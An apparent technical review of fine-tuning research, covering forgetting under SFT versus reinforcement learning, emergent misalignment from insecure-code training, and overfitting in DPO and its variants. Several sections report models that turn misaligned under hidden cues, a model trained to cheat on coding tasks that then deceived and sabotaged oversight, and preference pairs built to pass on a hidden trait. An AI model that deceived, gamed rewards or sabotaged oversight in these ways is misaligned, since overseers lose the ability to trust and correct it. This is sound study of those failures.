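Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much a model forgets when it learns the same new task through SFT or reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on maths questions, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. The reinforcement learning rewarded only correct results and had no KL penalty. Cautious training settings tend to reduce both learning and forgetting, so they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, programming and following instructions.

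As the model improved at the new task, its scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the maths experiment, even a small gain on the new task from SFT came with a large drop on the old benchmarks.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$, measured on prompts from the new task $\tau$:

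$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\Big[\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(y\mid x)\big]\Big]$$

A developer can calculate this divergence without knowing which old abilities are at risk. Shenfeld and colleagues tested it thoroughly on a toy problem. They trained a small network to sort handwritten digits into even and odd and to recognize items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different solutions could be fully correct. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, regardless of the training method. Measures of how much the network's weights had changed explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

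Training on a model's own answers keeps this divergence small. Imagine a model that solves an equation by factoring 50% of the time, solves it by substitution 10% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. Reinforcement learning samples these answers and rewards both correct methods. If it removes the wrong answers and leaves the balance between the right ones alone, factoring rises to 83% and substitution to 17%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this is the smallest move, in KL terms, that makes every answer correct. Now imagine an SFT dataset whose author always used substitution. It pulls the model towards 100% substitution, which is just as accurate but much further away: the divergence is 2.30, compared with 0.51. (The proof measures the divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above. In the toy problem, that version predicted forgetting almost as well.)

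Reinforcement learning's protective advantage over SFT comes from training on the model's own answers, not from pushing down the probability of wrong ones. On the chemistry task, a variant that ignored wrong answers behaved much like the full method. SimPO, a relative of DPO that trains on fixed pairs of right and wrong answers, behaved like SFT.

SFT therefore need not forget more than reinforcement learning. In the toy problem, SFT on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the starting network forgot less. A developer could sample a model's answers, keep the correct ones and fine-tune on those, without a reward model. RLHF also trains on the model's own answers and normally adds a KL penalty, so it should forget relatively little, but these experiments did not include RLHF. They also used small models, and nobody has explained why a large shift on one task should damage others.

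### What changes inside the model

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for signs of this difference in the models' internal activity. They trained the same starting models on 47,000 maths problems, either by SFT on a larger model's worked solutions or by reinforcement learning that checked only the final answer. Both methods raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a standard maths test from 40% to about 70%. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, its score fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT but only to 76.1% after reinforcement learning. On four other tests outside mathematics, its scores fell by two to eight points after SFT and rose slightly after reinforcement learning.

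The researchers then trained a sparse crosscoder, a network that describes the internal activity of several models with one shared list of features, which are recurring patterns in that activity. Training has added a feature if it helps to reconstruct only the fine-tuned model's activity, and discarded it if it helps to reconstruct only the starting model's. Most features were common to both models. SFT added many new features, mostly early in training, and discarded a good number of old ones. Reinforcement learning added and discarded far fewer.

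Shi and colleagues also identified a small set of features, 50 in one model and 16 in the other, that were more active after reinforcement learning, as measured on questions that only the retrained model got right. Switching these features off made the retrained models fail between 14% and 46% of those questions. Turning the features up in the starting models let those models answer between 12% and 56% of the questions they had failed. These figures overstate the features' effect because, on questions selected in this way, switching features off can only lower the score and turning them up can only raise it, and random guessing among four options would get about a quarter right.

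The results fit the account in *RL's Razor*, but the comparison between the methods is uneven. The learning rate for SFT was fifty times the rate for reinforcement learning, which alone could have caused more disruption. Training also stopped after one epoch, and Ren and colleagues found that performance losses at that stage can disappear with longer training.

### Poor answers and weaker refusals

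Longer training does not make up for poor examples. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the human-written maths solutions that lowered programming scores also made models worse at following instructions. After eight epochs of training on these solutions, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 37.8% on an instruction-following test, down from 54.8%.

Models can also become less safe when the new data is harmless. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which even small amounts of benign training data made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Including written reasoning in the training data seems to increase the loss of safety. Ren and colleagues used SFT to train models on long mathematical reasoning, and the models sometimes wrote justifications such as "for educational purposes" before producing harmful content. The loss of safety was much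 smaller when the researchers removed the reasoning from the training examples. These were base models with no safety training to lose, so the cause may be partly that they learned to work round obstacles in mathematics and then did the same with harmful requests.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered the best-known form of spill-over, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs. Each answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. The test questions were innocuous, such as "How do I make a quick buck?"

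The original study had two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code, to check whether any fine-tuning on code would have this effect. The other kept the insecure answers but had users ask for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither control produced broad misalignment.

How often the model misbehaved depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

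The effect varies widely across other models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure code and on insecure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned from the insecure code in each of two training runs. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship between the effect and model size. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the two results are compatible.

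Domingues and colleagues also tried to separate spill-over from forgetting. They excluded test questions on the subject of the training data, discarded incoherent answers, and tracked refusals and general ability alongside eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination. Their score is the increase in misbehaviour after fine-tuning divided by the largest possible increase. If a model deceives in 40% of answers before training and 70% after, the score is 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, while average refusal rates changed by at most about six percentage points, so lost refusals cannot account for most of the effect. Lost ability may account for some of it in Ministral-3-14B, which dropped almost seven points on general benchmarks.

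### Disputed causes

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, attribute this effect to characters that a model learns to imitate in pretraining. They produced the effect in GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One internal feature had become more active in every misaligned version. In ordinary text, this feature responds mostly to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. On this account, imitating a bad character lowers the training loss by making bad advice more probable, but the model also imitates the character's many other bad habits.

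The intervention is good evidence that the feature matters in GPT-4o, but it does not explain why some models are so much more susceptible than others. Schreiber and Goldstein blame excessive training. In their open models, misalignment from insecure code usually appeared late, and at the last checkpoint before it did, the models had learned on average 93% of the task. Reckless medical advice, however, made all 12 models misaligned early in training, and stopping in time left much of the task unlearned. Some of this misalignment is the trained behaviour itself, because advice that endangers patients is close to what the alignment test measures.

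Changing the training schedule may not be enough to prevent the problem. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong runs with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. They also found that a model's internal response to a test question before fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards, which suggests that part of the susceptibility exists before fine-tuning. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial properties of the dataset. They also found that sudden internal changes that earlier work had linked to misalignment did not consistently accompany it.

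### Reinforcement learning can cause spill-over too

Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model became broadly misaligned, and a version without safety training became even more misaligned. With supervised fine-tuning, the lack of safety training made no meaningful difference. However, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that safety training can either increase or reduce harmful misalignment, depending on the design of the training environment.

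In a more realistic experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real programming tasks. The models did not become broadly misaligned, but they deceived and sabotaged oversight more. This was not RLHF, because the rewards did not come from a model of human preferences, but it shows that spill-over does not depend on leaving out reinforcement learning. A reward model that favoured confident but wrong answers might have a similar effect.

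Fine-tuning a model on its own answers limits forgetting but gives only partial protection against misalignment on unrelated questions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on obviously false answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that asked for such answers. When they used the same prompt with unrelated questions, 11.6% of answers were misaligned if GPT-4.1 had written the training data and 21.6% if another model had. Training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not substantially help.

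### Why spill-over is not memorization

The misaligned models gave harmful answers that appeared nowhere in their training data. If they had merely memorized insecure code, they would have put the same flaws into new programs and answered questions about money as before. The control dataset with legitimate requests is especially strong evidence against memorization, because it contained the same insecure answers yet had almost no effect on ordinary questions. o3-mini also had no example answers to copy, since its grader supplied only a score.

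In Schreiber and Goldstein's results, spill-over resembles overfitting in one respect, because stopping training earlier often prevents it. But the usual test for overfitting would not detect it, because a held-out set of insecure programs only measures how well the model has learned to write insecure programs.

Surface details of the training data can still determine when the misbehaviour appears, even in the control with legitimate requests. Dubiński and colleagues retested that control with questions worded like the training requests, as material for a class. Models based on GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, although those based on GPT-4o stayed below 1%.

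### Mixing in general data

One possible remedy is to dilute the narrow data with good examples. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the proportion of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, and when only 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. The feature for dubious characters was already more active at 5% bad examples, when the misalignment score was still zero.

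Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data can hide the problem. They tested each model twice, once normally and once with a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string.

| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, normal test | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
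| GPT-4o, 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. These experiments tested mixing as a remedy for spill-over, so they do not show how well general data keeps a model from forgetting abilities such as programming.

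Adding good data afterwards has similar limits. Wang and colleagues reduced their insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1% with 35 training steps on secure code, using four examples at a time. However, Rao and colleagues found that such rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. The model passed the normal test, but with the Python format, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. RLHF may also leave some misalignment in place. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model remained misaligned in particular contexts after RLHF.

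## Why direct preference optimization overfits to its preference pairs

In DPO, the parameter β is meant to keep the model close to the reference model. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this constraint can fail completely. If every label for a pair favours the same answer, the model that minimises the DPO loss gives the other answer zero probability, however large β is.

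### Three labels that happen to agree

DPO's overfitting originates in the Bradley–Terry model, in which no finite gap between two scores gives a preference of 100%. So when the labels for a pair are unanimous, the best-fitting gap is infinite. The DPO optimum depends on this gap divided by β, which is still infinite.

Suppose that the reference model is equally likely to write either of two summaries, that β is 1, and that 80% of all raters would prefer the first. The score gap that matches an 80% preference is log 4, or about 1.39, so the optimum makes the first summary four times as likely as the second, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If only three raters label the pair, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that all three choose the first summary. The preference in the dataset is then 100%, and the optimum is 1 and 0. Raising β to 10 would change the optimum for the true preference to 0.53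 and 0.47, but the optimum for three unanimous labels would still be 1 and 0.

Many real datasets have just one label per pair, so the labels for each pair are always unanimous. In this example, one label in five would favour the weaker summary, and the optimum would then give the better one zero probability. Azar and colleagues point out that an answer's probability also falls to zero if it has never won a comparison. Such answers are common when the possible answers vastly outnumber the pairs, because most answers in the data appear only once or twice.

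An experiment with a toy model that chooses among three answers confirmed the effect. The dataset compared each pair of answers once, and one answer won both of its comparisons. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on that answer at every β tested.

A language model never gets that far. It uses the same weights for all its answers, so it can't set each probability separately, and developers stop training after a few passes at most. In a run of ordinary length, β does make a difference, even with unanimous labels. Let $h$ be the change since the start of training in the log odds between the preferred and the rejected answer:

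$$h=\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)$$

The DPO loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$. It is close to zero once $\beta h$ reaches about 4.6, where the model predicts the recorded choice with 99% confidence. With β at 1, the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have then grown 100-fold. With β at 0.1, they have grown by a factor of about $10^{20}$. A larger β therefore makes training slow down much closer to the reference model, but it doesn't give training a stopping point.

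Wrong labels also have more influence than right ones. DPO weights each pair by the probability the model gives the opposite choice, so a label the model agrees with at 90% confidence gets a weight of 0.1, and one it disagrees with at 90% confidence gets 0.9. A reasonably good model will disagree with most misclicks, so they produce some of the strongest updates. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) described this problem in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* and tried to reduce the influence of pairs on which an ensemble of models was uncertain. Their method improved on ordinary DPO, but they tested it on GPT-2 Medium, which is very small by current standards.

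### Why an underfitted reward model can protect RLHF

In theory, RLHF has the same flaw. A reward model that fitted unanimous labels perfectly would give the two answers an infinite score gap, and reinforcement learning would then drive the losing answer's probability to zero. Azar and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen in practice because reward models underfit. Developers regularize them or stop their training early, so the gap stays finite.

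Suppose the reward model's gap between the two summaries stops growing at three points. With β at 1, the RLHF optimum gives the summaries probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. With β at 10, it gives them 0.57 and 0.43. β can again hold the model near its starting point, even though the labels are still unanimous. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) repeats this diagnosis and describes the learned reward as an important source of regularization that DPO removes.

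A plausible explanation for why RLHF might overfit less than DPO is that its reward model fits the preference labels imperfectly. Reinforcement learning itself would add no protection. RLHF lets developers decide separately how closely to fit the labels and how far to move the language model. In DPO, one network does both, so the only way to fit the labels less closely is to train the language model less. Azar and colleagues did not test this explanation on an RLHF system.

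### Giving the loss a target

Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), which keeps β effective when labels are unanimous. They start from a general objective in which $\Psi$ can be any function that never decreases:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

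Here $p(y\succ y')$ is the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $\mu$ is the distribution that the dataset's answers came from. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO and RLHF both correspond to $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.3% increases this $\Psi$ about as much as raising it from 50% to 60%, and $\Psi$ is infinite at 100%. IPO uses $\Psi(q)=q$, so the first term is the share of comparisons that the model wins. This share can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty can always balance it.

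The derivation begins in the same way as for DPO. Write $p(y\succ\mu)$ for the probability that $y$ beats a random answer from $\mu$. The best model is the reference model reweighted by $\exp(p(y\succ\mu)/\beta)$. Comparing two answers cancels the rescaling factor, which leaves a condition on the change in their log odds:

$$h^*(y,y')=\frac{p(y\succ\mu)-p(y'\succ\mu)}{\beta}$$

Training could push the model's own $h$ towards this value with a squared error, except that nobody knows the two win rates on the right. Azar and colleagues prove that the recorded label can stand in for them. If the two answers are independent draws from $\mu$, replacing the difference in win rates with 1 when $y$ won and 0 when it lost changes the average squared error only by a constant. Each pair counts twice, once in each order. With the winner first, the target is $1/\beta$, and with the loser first, it is 0.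 The average of the two errors is

$$\tfrac12\Big(h-\tfrac1\beta\Big)^2+\tfrac12h^2=\Big(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\text{constant}$$

This gives the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\right]$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, but the IPO loss is lowest at $h = 1/(2\beta)$ and rises beyond it. In the example with three unanimous labels and $\beta = 1$, IPO's target for $h$ is 0.5, and the optimal probabilities of the two summaries are 0.62 and 0.38. The table gives the optimal probability of the first summary under each loss.

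| Labels | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the true 80% preference | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Three labels, all for the first summary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

A chance run of matching labels moves the IPO optimum only slightly. IPO's advantage is that a developer can choose how far the model moves, but this doesn't make it more accurate. The same β has different effects in the DPO and IPO losses. With β at 0.36, IPO would give 0.8 for the unanimous labels. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible answers, where the trained model stayed near the reference model when β was high.

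### How answers get worse during training

The best evidence from language models is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using about 92,000 preference pairs. They compared three losses, DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat those in the dataset on 256 held-out posts.

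With all three losses, the win rate rose, peaked and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model increased. When the constraint was loose (small β), most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after only a quarter of the data. They got worse during the rest of the single epoch, while their divergence kept growing.

The summaries began to deteriorate while the models were still training on new pairs, so the decline came from over-optimization rather than from memorizing repeated pairs. This happened partly because DPO can shift probability to answers that nobody rated.

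IPO was less prone to the problem and generally stayed closer to the reference model, as Azar and colleagues had predicted. The results for SLiC complicate their explanation, though. Its loss is $\max(0,\,1-\beta h)$, which is zero once $h$ reaches $1/\beta$, so it also stops pushing a pair apart at a finite distance. It still performed much like DPO. The lack of a stopping point in the DPO loss therefore can't be the whole explanation. IPO differs from SLiC in that it also pulls the model back when it overshoots. (Rafailov and colleagues scaled IPO so that its target was $1/\beta$, twice the distance in the original version.)

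Rafailov and colleagues also fitted a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier found for RLHF:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]}$$

Here $R$ is the win rate, whereas in the RLHF version it is the score from a trusted reward model. The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the results, and the curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as this formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall in quality much more firmly than they support the formula itself.

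The usual training statistics did not help detect overfitting. For DPO and SLiC, a model's win rate had little or no correlation with either its loss or its accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Among models of the same size, there was no visible relationship.

The same kind of curve describes RLHF, so leaving out the reward model does not create over-optimization, though it may worsen the problem. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Tang and colleagues in which methods that train on fresh answers and methods that use a fixed dataset both over-optimized, but quality fell further with the fixed dataset.

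### Why the constraint weakens as the model moves

Nguyen and colleagues explain this difference by looking at the DPO loss near the start of training, when $h$ is small:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta h)\approx\log 2-\frac{\beta h}{2}+\frac{\beta^2h^2}{8}$$

The middle term raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the squared term pulls the model back toward the reference model. If the answers in the pairs come from the model in training, the squared term pulls in the same direction as a true KL penalty. This is roughly true at the start of training, because the model is still identical to the reference model. Later the model writes different answers, but DPO still measures $h$ on the original pairs. The squared term then restrains the model on answers it would no longer write and does little to restrain it on the answers it now writes.

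In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B to summarize, using a separate reward model as the ground truth for quality. With β at 0.01, DPO did best after 30–40% of the data and then declined. So did several variants designed to prevent over-optimization, including one that added a supervised fine-tuning loss and another that penalized length.

Their remedy is to multiply each pair's loss by a weight that compares how probable its two answers are under the current model and under the reference model:

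$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

This weighting gives more influence to pairs whose responses the model might still write, and it caps the weights so that a few pairs don't dominate. With it, the models' performance did not decline even at the lowest β. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred the weighted model's answers to the dataset's preferred answers 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for ordinary DPO.

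Some of this benefit is a form of early stopping. Nguyen and colleagues found that the weights shrank during training, so fewer pairs had any effect and the model gradually stopped changing. This is useful because it doesn't require testing the answers during training, but it doesn't show that the model was still learning from the later pairs.

### Combining models trained on different pairs

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more recent method, PEPO, which uses disagreement between models to detect overfitting. If a few lucky labels make one model overrate an answer, models trained on other pairs are unlikely to make the same mistake.

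PEPO splits the preference pairs into separate subsets and trains one version of the model on each, with a slightly more cautious form of the DPO loss. The versions share most of their weights and differ only in small added components, which saves memory. To write an answer, PEPO takes the lowest probability that any version gives to each possible next token and rescales the results to sum to one. If two versions give a word a probability of 30% and the third gives it 2%, PEPO starts from 2%. (In the exact form of the method, this comparison applies to whole answers, which is much slower.)

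The guarantee concerns how far PEPO can fall short of some better model $\pi^*$, measured by true reward minus the KL penalty. This shortfall shrinks as the number of pairs $N$ grows, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, where

$$C^*=\sum_x\nu(x)\sum_y\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\nu(x)$ is how often users send the prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the dataset's answers. $C^*$ is higher when the data cover the better model's answers less well. If that model always gives an answer that makes up a tenth of the data for that prompt, $C^*$ is 10. If the answer makes up a thousandth, $C^*$ is 1,000. The corresponding result for DPO depends on the worst coverage among all possible models, so the data would have to include practically every possible answer, even terrible ones.

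Two earlier variants, χ²PO and a combination of DPO with SFT, have guarantees like PEPO's, but these require knowing the distribution that produced the answers. Developers who reuse answers from proprietary models don't know that distribution. PEPO doesn't require this knowledge, but its proof covers only a finite list of prompts and answers, each with its own adjustable probability. The full bound also grows with the number of possible answers, which for text is so large that the bound is too loose to be useful for a real language model. Barla and colleagues say the main open problem is extending the result to more general models.

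The experiments are better evidence for PEPO. Barla and colleagues trained models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a public set of answers from many language models. They then used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to compare each trained model's answers with those of its starting model. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. PEPO's rose and then levelled off if the ensemble was large enough, which meant two or three versions for the smaller models. Too many versions made the results worse because each had too little data. The table shows win rates against the starting model, each at its best epoch.

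| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

These results come from a single random seed. The comparison over epochs also favours PEPO because, when it uses three versions, each trains on a third of the pairs and so gets a third as many updates per epoch as DPO. Some of PEPO's stability may therefore come from less training.

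PEPO also has practical drawbacks. It must run several versions of the model to generate each token. It also doesn't produce a single set of weights for a later training stage to start from, so it can't be used in recipes like Olmo 3's, where reinforcement learning follows DPO.

### When to stop

Stopping training early is the simplest defence, but held-out loss is a poor guide to when to stop. Barla and colleagues found that DPO checkpoints with a higher held-out loss often had better win rates, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss meant missing the best one. Developers can instead monitor the quality of answers during training, though this takes time and computing power. Barla and colleagues generated and judged answers at every epoch in their own experiments, so they go too far when they conclude that such monitoring is impossible and that early stopping therefore can't solve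 the problem.

Developers of open models tune how much preference data they train on. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues found that performance on different tasks peaked at different amounts of data and got worse with training beyond the peak, so they tried several dataset sizes and chose a compromise. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports similar tuning for an 8-billion-parameter model, where training on part of a set of 264,806 pairs was typically slightly better than using all of it.

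More pairs do not help much if they repeat the same prompts. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), a small model was trained to write sonnets on 325 pairs built from just 65 prompts, and the best checkpoint was the one from before DPO began. Smaller sets of 65 and 97 pairs, without this repetition, gave slight improvements. The differences were tiny, so this is only weak evidence that repetition caused the worse result.

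### How to choose β

A higher β usually makes training more stable but may limit how good the model can get. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025) reports this trade-off for DPO on reasoning problems. The same trade-off appeared with SimPO, where a run with β at 10 collapsed later than one with β at 2 but had a slightly lower peak score.

DPO needs a higher β when its preference labels are noisy. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), a model judged its own answers, often without being able to tell good from bad. With β at 0.1, a common default, the DPO-trained model solved 5.06% of problems at the first attempt. The best configuration, with β at 5, solved 13.56%, which was still worse than SFT. If the judge's labels are close to random, a high β limits the harm by keeping the model close to the reference model, but there may be little to gain from training on those labels.

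Developers can't safely rely on a default value of β. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) found that results depend on β and the learning rate together, and that good settings do not reliably carry over to another model size or set of preference pairs. Developers also can't use the DPO loss to choose between values of β, because β is part of the loss.

Accuracy on held-out pairs can be compared across values of β, but it may miss a bias the model has learned from the data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes training on preference pairs selected to pass on a hidden trait. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 improved held-out accuracy but also made the model pick up more of the trait. At 0.64, accuracy improved further and the trait weakened. A tighter constraint therefore does not reliably protect against bias in the data, and at moderate values of β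 it can make the bias stronger.

The best β can be much lower when DPO uses fresh answers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested several values in online DPO, and the lowest, 0.002, produced the best answers according to a separate, trusted judge. The model's peak Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons, was 1,122 at that value and 357 at 0.1. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' explanation, since new pairs keep covering the answers the model currently writes. The result covers only a limited stretch of training, so it doesn't show that a very low β would remain safe in a longer run.

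### Whether larger models overfit less

In the Pythia experiments, larger models over-optimized less. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference model and began to over-optimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to it, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Rafailov and colleagues did not have the computing power to test anything larger. They found the same pattern of over-optimization with DPO and SLiC in the newer 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, on a dialogue dataset.

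Later work shows that the problem persists at 7 or 8 billion parameters. Barla and colleagues report the rise and fall for all their starting models, the largest of which had 34 billion. But they trained for several epochs, whereas the Pythia models declined within one, so the two sets of results don't show how fast the problem shrinks as models get larger.

Theory does not settle whether larger models overfit more. A larger model can fit individual labels more closely, including wrong ones, which should bring it nearer to the extreme optimum that Azar and colleagues describe. But it may also learn more from each pair about what makes an answer good. The strongest current models are far larger than any in these experiments, and their developers have not published comparable curves. DPO can probably over-optimize at that scale too, but developers can't determine from the Pythia results how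 much data is too much or which β to use.

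## How preference training raises the probability of answers nobody rated

The model affects the DPO loss only through the ratio of the probabilities it gives two answers. Suppose a model initially gives the three-sentence and five-sentence summaries of the daylight saving article a probability of 4% each. Training could change these to 8% and 2%, or to 0.4% and 0.1%. The ratio is 4 in both cases, so the loss is identical. In the second case, though, 7.5 percentage points of probability have moved to summaries that no rater has looked at, and some may be much worse than either rated summary.

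The gap exists because the DPO derivation cancels the rescaling factor $Z(x)$, the only part that connected the two rated answers to all the others.

### One comparison and three answers

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives an extreme example with three possible answers. The dataset contains one comparison, in which the first answer was preferred to the second. The reference model never writes the third.

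| | Answer 1, preferred | Answer 2, rejected | Answer 3, unrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One minimum of the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Result of RLHF | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If $a$ and $b$ are the trained model's probabilities for the first two answers, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\log\left(1+\Big(\frac{b}{a}\Big)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss reaches its minimum of zero when $b=0$, for any positive $a$. A model that gives the third answer 90% of the time can therefore have zero loss.

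The zero for the second answer comes from the unanimous label, which makes the KL constraint fail. The 0.9 for the third answer is a separate problem that would remain even if raters disagreed. With an 80% preference and β at 1, the DPO optimum requires only that $a$ be four times $b$. Probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 satisfy this, and so do 0.08, 0.02 and 0.9. IPO has the same problem because its target also applies only to the ratio.

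In RLHF, the KL term rules out the bad solution. The best model under the RLHF objective is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a finite weight that depends on its reward, so an answer that the reference model never writes still has zero probability. Giving such an answer any probability would make the KL penalty infinite.

Real language models give every answer some probability, so they are protected only to a degree. If the reference model wrote the third answer once in a thousand times, the reward model would have to score it 8.4 times β higher than the first for the RLHF optimum to make it nine times as probable. That is 8.4 points with β at 1, but only 0.84 points with β at 0.1, an error a reward model could well make. RLHF also applies its penalty to the answers the model is currently writing, so it would penalize the third answer if that answer became common.

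Xu and colleagues generalize the example in a theorem about RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO), its usual reinforcement-learning algorithm. If the reward model and the language model both reach their optimum, any model that RLHF could produce from a preference dataset also minimizes the DPO loss. This is because a model that is optimal for some reward encodes that reward in its own probabilities, so its DPO loss equals the reward model's loss. But the DPO loss also has minima that RLHF can't produce, as the three-answer example proves.

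So DPO can reach any bad solution that RLHF can reach by exploiting a faulty reward model, and it can reach others too. But the theorem only describes which solutions are possible, not what the model will be like when developers stop training.

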